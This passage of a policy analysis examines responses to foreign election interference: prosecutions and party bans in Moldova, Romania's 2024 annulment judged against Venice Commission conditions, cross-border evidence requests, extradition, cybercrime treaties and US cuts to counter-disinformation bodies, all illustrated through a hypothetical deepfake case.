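The Telenești conviction came on 1 December 2026, four years after the money moved. The court also ordered the confiscation of 2.53 million lei, about $145,000 (Tribuna, 2026, *Președinta organizației teritoriale Telenești a fostului Partid Politic „Șor”, recunoscută vinovată*). Witnesses in the Bozbei case described how money went to activists (Ursachi, 2026, *O fostă secretară a partidului „Șansă”, condamnată, în prima instanță*). The Surdu case began with a newspaper investigation (Nistor, 2026, *„Tanti Raia” și alți doi protagoniști ai investigației „În Slujba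 Moscovei”, condamnați*). Prosecutors are appealing for harsher sentences.

In Moldova, acting against people at home has only partly solved the problem of reach. Calmis's *Șor și cei 40 de complici* reports that at least 17 of 40 Shor associates on trial fled before conviction. Nesterovschi disappeared just before his sentencing. If those 40 are typical of the network, P(within reach) for a domestic intermediary is below 0.6, not the 1.0 in the invented example. Calmis's *Câți bani (nu) a recuperat Republica Moldova* reports that the state has recovered only about 5% of the money that courts ordered 23 members of the network to repay. The prison terms are probably a better deterrent than the confiscations, at least for people who can't easily leave.

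### Banning one party after another

Moldova's Constitutional Court banned Shor's party in June 2023. His network then backed other parties. Officials removed one of them, Șansă, from the local elections that November, two days before the vote. In 2025 the Central Electoral Commission refused to register Victory, a bloc that Shor had founded in Moscow. Two days before that year's parliamentary vote, it also excluded two pro-Russian parties, Heart of Moldova and Greater Moldova, over alleged illegal financing.

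The sponsor could replace each banned party, as happened with the Doppelganger domains. But a party is harder to replace than a website because it needs candidates, members and a registration that officials can refuse, so the bans probably disrupted Shor's network more than the domain seizures disrupted Doppelganger. The bans also took choices away from voters, and two days is too short for a serious appeal.

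Secret funding can be hard to recognize from a party's program. In November 2026 prosecutors sent Shor for trial over more than $452,000 that he allegedly arranged for ALDE, a party whose pro-European views would not have suggested a link to Moscow. Tribuna's *Ilan Șor* (2026) reports that the alleged aim was to preserve the group's political influence by competing in local elections.

### When a court may annul an election

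After the Romanian ruling, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may annul an election. Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out these conditions:

1. Annulment must be a last resort, and it must do less harm than letting the flawed result stand.
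2. Clearly established facts must prove serious irregularities.
3. The irregularities may have changed the outcome. The court doesn't need proof that they did.
4. The affected candidates must be able to present evidence and arguments, and the court must give detailed reasons.
5. The decision may not rest on classified intelligence alone, which can serve only as context.

If a court acts on its own initiative, it must show what evidence it relied on. Foreign interference can count toward annulment as much as a violation by a candidate. But the Commission found it "hard to see" how the form or content of candidates' messages could justify annulment. By this standard, a candidate's misleading deepfake would rarely be enough to annul an election, but secret payments to spread it could be, if they broke campaign finance law and were large enough to affect the result.

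The third condition is easier to check when the errors are in counting than when they are in campaigning. Austria's constitutional court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 after officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal votes, more than twice the winning margin of about 31,000. Nobody can make a similar count of the votes that a TikTok campaign changed.

| Condition | Romania, first round of 2024 | Moldova, referendum of 2024 |
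| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious irregularities established | Partly: unmarked paid posts, but an unproven foreign sponsor | Largely: mass payments, with some convictions since |
| Possible effect on the outcome | Yes | On the margin, but the side that the network opposed won |
| Affected candidates heard | Apparently not before the ruling | Not applicable, since no court annulled the vote |
| Evidence beyond intelligence | Little at the time of the ruling | Police evidence and later trials |

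In Romania, a very small effect could have changed who came second. Keeping Georgescu out of the runoff would have required a much larger one. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so about one in six of his voters would have had to stay at home. A campaign with hundreds of millions of views might have had an effect that large, but according to the Venice Commission, Romania is one of the countries where a judge must find an effect more likely than not. The published evidence gives little basis for estimating that probability.

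*Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece in Brussels Signal, objects that the notes contained redactions and that the president released only an extract from the foreign intelligence service's note. These objections are serious because voters could not check the basis for canceling their votes. But the title is too strong, because the tax authority confirmed some of the payments, though only after the ruling. *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR, says the annulment violated several democratic standards. The Venice Commission itself did not reach that conclusion, and said it would not examine the facts or the Romanian decision.

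The ruling appears to have failed the Commission's fourth condition and probably the fifth. Whether it met the second is less clear. The judges had only days to decide, and a runoff between two candidates whom voters had chosen under false pretenses would have been hard to undo. But almost every case will be this urgent, so urgency can't excuse a lack of public evidence.

Barring Georgescu from the rerun needs a separate justification from annulling the vote, because it penalizes him. Annulment protects voters, so it can be appropriate even if the candidate did nothing wrong. The Venice Commission notes that most European countries it surveyed in 2009 let a candidate stand again after a vote was annulled because of that candidate's violations, though a criminal conviction may lead to a ban. Georgescu had no conviction when officials barred him.

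Annulling Moldova's referendum would have made no sense, because the network lost and a new vote would have given it a second chance. Annulment is useful only against interference that seems to have succeeded, so Moldova had to rely on exclusions and prosecutions.

### Staging foreign support for a rival

If officials can remove a candidate for receiving hidden foreign support, the candidate's opponents have a reason to fake that support. In country D, a party could pay the freelancer in A for a flattering deepfake of its rival, spread it through accounts that appear to be Russian, and tip off a reporter. The rival would have no record of the arrangement because they had no part in it. A foreign state could do the same to remove a candidate it disliked or to get the election annulled.

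No one has shown that this happened in Romania or Moldova, but some of the elements it would require have appeared. The PNL's money paid for videos that helped Georgescu, whatever the party intended. Shor allegedly funded a party whose program he opposed. Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over* quotes monitors who said networks of fake accounts promoted both Simion and Crin Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate, in Romania's 2025 rerun. If fake support were enough to exclude a candidate, officials could have removed leading candidates from opposing camps.

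Excluding candidates only if they knew about the support would be a safeguard, but it would also protect those who avoid finding out who is helping them. For money, a possible model is the American rule on foreign donations, which also covers recipients who ignore warning signs. That rule would be harder to apply to online support, because a candidate can't question 25,000 anonymous accounts.

A smaller penalty would give rivals less reason to stage support for a candidate. Germany's triple penalty, for example, hurts a party but leaves it on the ballot, so a rival would gain much less from provoking it than from getting the leading candidate removed. Officials could reserve exclusion for cases where messages, bank records or testimony tie the candidate to the sponsor. That would let some guilty candidates stay in the race, but a wrongful exclusion is worse, because it also deprives the candidate's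 supporters of their choice.

### How much of it was AI

The Romanian court cited the "non-transparent" use of AI among its reasons but did not identify a particular deepfake. The published evidence is mostly about influencers, hashtags and coordinated accounts. Some of those accounts were probably automated, but posting the same comment thousands of times does not require generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system, which uses AI to choose which videos people see, may have mattered a great deal. Rules on AI election content don't cover such systems, because the videos they recommend can be genuine.

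AI played a clearer part in Moldova, though still a small one. Deepfakes of Sandu circulated from late 2023, and organizers told the undercover BBC reporter to use ChatGPT to help write posts, but not so much that the posts stopped seeming natural. Shor's network spent $39 million on people, which would have bought 26,000 deepfakes at the $1,500 that the freelancer in A charged.

A label on every AI-made post would therefore have changed little in either election. Rules on campaign money and paid posts covered much more of what happened. This could change as AI becomes better at imitating ordinary users, because a sponsor may no longer need to pay someone 3,000 lei a month to write posts. But sponsors would still need real people to vote and to persuade their neighbors in person.

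## Cooperation between governments, and where it has been withdrawn

Moldova convicted Ilan Shor in his absence over a bank theft but could not bring him back from Moscow. Moldova also wanted Vladimir Plahotniuc, who once led its governing party, over the same theft. Greek police arrested him at Athens airport in July 2025, and Greece handed him over two months later, three days before Moldova's parliamentary election. Both men faced serious charges over the theft, so the different outcomes depended largely on which government had to hand them over.

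Country D would need similar help from A, B and C to build its case. Governments can also help each other less formally, by passing on warnings or by exposing an operation together. Since early 2025 the United States has closed or left many of the bodies it used for this.

### One request for evidence, step by step

Suppose D's police want to know who opened the account that posted the deepfake. They first ask C to have the platform preserve its records. A request for mutual legal assistance then usually goes through these stages:

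1. D's investigators describe the facts, the offence and the records they want, and have the request translated.
2. D's central authority, usually its justice ministry, checks the request and sends it to its counterpart in C.
3. Officials in C decide whether their law allows them to help. They often send the request back with questions.
4. A prosecutor in C asks a judge for an order or a search warrant.
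5. The platform hands over the records, and officials in C review them and send them to D.

A Canadian police officer testified (openparliament.ca) that getting the data back could take 30 to 50 days at the search-warrant stage alone, and that a total of 18 months was "not uncommon, sadly". In the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), ten countries complained of delays of 6 to 24 months. The complaint was still common in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), where 73% of the EU judges and prosecutors surveyed named slowness as one of their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU.

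D's election is nine days away, so even a reply that took six months would come more than five months after the vote. D may also have to make its requests one after another, because the platform's records might lead to a bank in B, and the bank's records to an owner somewhere else. Three requests in a row would take a year and a half at six months each, or six years at 24 months each.

The records may also disappear in the meantime. In the same survey, 41% of respondents had found that data was already gone when they asked for it. Another 43% had made no such requests that year, so among those who had made requests, the share was about 72%.

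Police can get information faster by asking a foreign company directly for basic account data, such as the phone number or internet address used at registration, which the company may provide voluntarily. About 76% of the EU's direct requests in Europol and Eurojust's 2024 sample succeeded. Police forces also share information with each other 10 to 50 times as often as they use the formal procedure, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, but courts often can't accept that information as evidence. D might therefore learn the freelancer's name before the election but be unable to prove anything in court.

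### Dual criminality

Many countries will help another government only if the act would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality. Some apply it to every request, and others only to requests that require coercive measures, such as a search. The offence does not need to have the same name in both countries. Officials in the country receiving the request ask whether the same act would have been a crime if committed there.

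Fraud and murder pass this test almost everywhere, but deceptive political speech often fails it. If C is the United States, no federal law prohibits the deepfake itself, and The Regulatory Review notes that the First Amendment broadly protects even anonymous political speech. Federal law allows a search warrant on behalf of a foreign government only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison under federal or state law. D might meet this condition by citing Maryland's law, which sets a maximum sentence of five years, but an American judge could still refuse the warrant on free-speech grounds.

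Only 6% of respondents to the Europol and Eurojust survey listed First Amendment objections among their main problems with countries outside the EU. Most requests concern crimes such as fraud, where the objection would never arise, so the low figure does not show that requests about speech usually succeed.

Countries also refuse requests for other reasons. In 2014, Australia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had to refuse requests about political offences, while Finland could choose whether to. Political offences traditionally cover crimes against the state, such as treason, and it is unclear whether an election deepfake would count. France and Bulgaria could refuse requests about petty offences, so a request from D could fail if D punishes a missing AI label only with a small fine. If the fine is administrative, as under the EU's AI Act, mutual legal assistance may not be available at all, because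 it is mainly for criminal cases.

D could instead investigate the payment as money laundering or the impersonation as identity fraud. American prosecutors similarly used sanctions and trademark law against Doppelganger. But the country that provides the evidence often limits its use to the crime named in the request, so D might win a case about the money but be unable to use the same records in a case about the video.

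### When extradition works

Extradition usually has stricter conditions. Most treaties require that the offence carry at least a year in prison in both countries, and many exclude political offences. Under the rule of specialty, the requesting country may try the person only for the crimes for which they were extradited.

Even close allies can disagree about a political case. In 2018 a German court refused to surrender the former Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont to Spain for rebellion, because his conduct would not have been an equivalent crime in Germany. The court approved his surrender for misuse of public funds, but Spain could not then have tried him for rebellion, so it withdrew the request. The European arrest warrant waives dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries, for 32 types of serious crime. These include fraud and corruption but not election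 offences.

Romania had more success with Horațiu Potra, the mercenary leader now on trial with Georgescu. Police in Dubai detained Potra in September 2025, and he was back in Romania two months later. Like Plahotniuc, Potra faced charges unrelated to online posts. Someone wanted only for a deepfake would be much harder to extradite.

### The two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on cybercrime and electronic evidence. Its second protocol would let investigators ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's identity, or a foreign registrar for the name behind a web domain, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. It would also speed up requests between governments and make joint investigations easier. The protocol's emergency procedure covers only imminent risks to someone's life or safety, which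 an election deepfake rarely creates.

Fifty-two countries have signed the protocol. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and the Council of Europe still counted four in autumn 2026, although Eurojust's president had expected it to start that August. Hungary and Costa Rica, the latest to ratify, both require anyone who sends an order to a company on their territory to notify their prosecutors at the same time, according to Overheid.nl's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. This gives prosecutors a chance to object, but it adds a step to sending orders directly to companies.

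The United Nations adopted a separate cybercrime convention in December 2024. It would set up 24-hour contact points and require countries to share electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. South Korea's deepfake offence, which has a seven-year maximum, would qualify, but Louisiana's, which has a two-year maximum, would not. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed, not including the United States, but that only three have ratified, out of the 40 needed. Those three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

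The EU already has a faster procedure for its own members. Since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can order a service in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. In March, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that were late in adopting the accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). American companies may face conflicting duties, because US law generally forbids them to give the content of messages to foreign governments, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out.

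| Route | What D could obtain | Time | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual legal assistance | Any kind of evidence | 6 to 24 months in the 2014 complaints | In use |
| Budapest protocol, order sent to the company | Subscriber's identity | 30 days | Four of five ratifications |
| Budapest protocol, order sent through the government | Subscriber or traffic data | About 65 or 90 days | Four of five ratifications |
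| EU production order | Any stored data | 10 days | In use within the EU, except Denmark |
| UN convention | Evidence of serious crimes | No fixed limit | Three of 40 ratifications |

If D were an EU member and sent an order on the day the video appeared, the company could answer the day after the election and still meet the deadline. That deadline would be a big improvement for a prosecutor, but an answer after the election wouldn't help voters.

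Neither treaty would solve the problem of dual criminality, and there are good reasons not to want one that did. Russia proposed the UN convention and asked for it to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Negotiators agreed on hacking and fraud instead. Making deceptive political speech a crime everywhere would have let D request the freelancer's data, but it would also have let Russia request data on its critics abroad by calling their writing deceptive. Propp warns that a UN meeting on a further protocol in January 2027 gives Russia another chance. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) adds that governments still have not agreed how far civil society groups may take part in overseeing the existing convention.

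### Alerts, joint statements and help for Moldova

Governments can warn each other about foreign interference without a treaty. In 2018 the G7 countries set up a Rapid Response Mechanism, coordinated by Canada, to share information about foreign threats to democracy. Its clearest results come from the Canadian unit. In October 2023 that unit exposed a network, probably linked to China, that had flooded the social media pages of dozens of Canadian politicians with comments. The network had also used likely deepfakes of a Chinese-Canadian commentator. As a group, the G7 has mostly produced reports and joint statements, such as one in September 2025 about Iran's intimidation of dissidents abroad. These may be useful, but nobody has shown that they stopped an operation.

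The EU's Rapid Alert System has linked officials in member states with EU institutions since March 2019. The European Court of Auditors found in 2021 that the system had helped countries share information but had not yet issued an alert. Officials may have used it more since then, but they share the material privately, so outsiders can't judge whether any warning changed what a government did.

Joint public attributions are better documented. In February 2024 France, Germany and Poland exposed Portal Kombat, a network of at least 193 websites that republished Russian propaganda, but the network kept growing. That June, four months before Moldova's presidential election, the United States, Britain and Canada warned that Russia was planning to interfere in it. Moldova had time to prepare, but Shor's network still sent its $39 million.

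In July 2024, the US Justice Department seized two domains and identified 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm, and X suspended the accounts. The Regulatory Review names two of the AI-generated personas, Sue Williamson and Ricardo Abbott, who posed as ordinary Americans. The FBI also joined Canadian and Dutch agencies in publishing a technical description of the bot farm's software so that other platforms could look for signs of its use. The evidence was on an American platform and US authorities could seize the domains, so the main disruption did not require a long wait for foreign records.

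Sanctions are harder to coordinate. Britain sanctioned the Moscow center linked to Storm-1516 almost a year after the United States did, which gave the center time to move any British business elsewhere.

Moldova received the most practical help. The EU opened a civilian mission there in 2023 to advise the government on foreign interference, and it sent a team of specialists in hybrid threats before the 2025 election. Two days before that vote, Serbian police arrested two men suspected of training more than 150 people from Moldova and Romania to fight the police. Moldova could not have made those arrests or secured Plahotniuc's return from Greece alone. The advisers' effect is much harder to judge, because Moldova's own raids and party bans happened at the same time. The United States was a major donor until February 2025, when the Trump administration canceled a $22 million program for Moldova's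 political process, along with many others.

### What the United States closed or left

| Body or agreement | Its role | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign influence and warned platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi closed it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protected election systems and warned local officials | Lost about 1,000 employees and much of its election work from 2025 |
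| State Department's office on foreign disinformation | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the intelligence director's office | Combined intelligence from several agencies | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its core work |
| State Department agreements with about 22 countries in Europe and Africa | Joint work against state disinformation | The department ended them in September 2025 |
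| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki | Research and training for member governments | The administration announced its withdrawal in January 2026 |

The administration's main stated reasons were that these bodies had censored Americans, that officials had used them against political opponents, and that they cost too much. Bondi's order, part of the memo that also limited foreign-agent prosecutions, was meant to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Rubio put the cost of the State Department's office at more than $50 million a year.

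The censorship complaint has some basis. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned social media companies to expect leaks of hacked material. Facebook and Twitter then limited the spread of a genuine *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, though the FBI already had the laptop. CISA forwarded local officials' complaints about posts to the platforms, but had stopped by the 2022 midterms. When an agency flags posts to a company it could also investigate, it puts pressure on that company even without giving an order.

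But this is an argument against government contact with platforms about particular posts. It doesn't explain why the FBI or CISA should stop telling a county clerk about a Russian operation, or why the State Department should stop sharing information with Poland. The administration could have banned contact with platforms about posts and kept the other two.

The cost argument is hard to assess because some of the work moved elsewhere. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, expected to spend about $250,000 on private security tests, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026). If every state did the same, the total would be $12.5 million, compared with the $10 million that the administration cut from two cybersecurity initiatives. This comparison is rough because the initiatives did not pay for the same tests and the staff cuts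 saved more.

### What election officials noticed in 2026

The intelligence agencies kept watching Russia, China and Iran but had trouble passing on what they found. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report, which drew on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported weaker cooperation with technology companies as well as states.

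CISA published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms. It covered software flaws, hacked voter databases and bomb threats but mentioned no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, described the agency's communications as "sporadic and irregular, to say the least" and wanted the old intelligence briefings back. Bellows is a Democrat, so she had political reasons to criticize the administration. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was more positive and said CISA still reviewed the state's public websites for free. Warner also acknowledged the cuts at CISA, and his office had hired an adviser who was leaving the agency.

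More briefings might not be enough to restore trust. Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, reports that some state officials were building their own networks for sharing information, and that some worried they could face a criminal investigation if they did not follow federal directives. An official who is afraid of the Justice Department may hesitate to call the FBI about a suspicious video.

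On 24 October 2024, a fake video circulated that appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office attributed it to Russia the next day. Two years later, the best-known public attribution of the Talarico video came from Clemson University and private research companies. Those researchers have no access to intercepted messages, and a federal statement would probably have received more attention.

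Nobody has measured how the cuts affected the vote, or whether foreign operations grew because of them. The effect on other countries is even less clear. France and Canada still have their own monitoring units, but smaller countries had relied more on American intelligence. The decisions in the table did not change the treaties on evidence and extradition, so D can still send the United States a formal request, though it will have to wait for a response.

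### The dispute over platform rules

The United States has also penalized foreigners for regulating American platforms. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor Americans. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four, Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, ran organizations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. Rubio accused the five of pressing American companies to suppress American views. European governments replied that the Act applies to what companies do in Europe and that elected legislators had passed it.

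American users can be harmed if a platform changes its worldwide rules to satisfy EU regulators or deletes a post everywhere. That objection is much weaker for an order that hides a post only in the country holding the election. The bans also treat a campaigner who reports posts under a law the same as an official who wrote it. Campaigners cannot order platforms to do anything, and barring them discourages the outside monitoring that found many of the undeclared ads on Facebook.

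The American and European governments disagree about what counts as interference. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in Munich that Romania had annulled its election on flimsy evidence. If the American government regards a European response to Russian interference as censorship, it is unlikely to grant an informal request for help.

### Which tasks need another government

D needs help from abroad to put the freelancer on trial, because only A can make the arrest and only B can compel the bank to produce its records. D can try the freelancer in absentia if its law allows, as Moldova did with Shor, but it will still need evidence and will have no one in custody to punish.

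D can warn its own voters without anyone's permission. Three weeks before Canada's 2025 election, a federal task force announced that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party was running an operation about Mark Carney, the prime minister. The task force named the account and published estimates of its audience, but did not have to identify any person to a criminal standard of proof. Intelligence from allies can make such a warning faster and more reliable.

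It also matters who issues a warning, because a government can invent foreign interference as well as expose it. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reports that, before the American midterms, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees wanted intelligence officials to be immediately reachable in case President Trump alleged interference to discredit results he disliked. In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides on the most serious warnings during a campaign, which is probably better than leaving the decision to a leader who is on the ballot.

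D can also order the platform to hide the video from users in D, if the platform has money or staff there. C's government can retaliate against D's officials but cannot cancel the order. In July 2025, the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X, and it lifted the sanctions that December. Brazil's electoral court still fined Meta in November 2026. A small country that depends on American trade or military protection might have given in.

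With nine days left before the election, D should use the first day to ask for the data to be preserved, warn voters and order the platform to act. It should also send the formal requests that week. They won't affect the election, but they could lead to the freelancer's arrest on a later trip through a cooperating country such as Greece.
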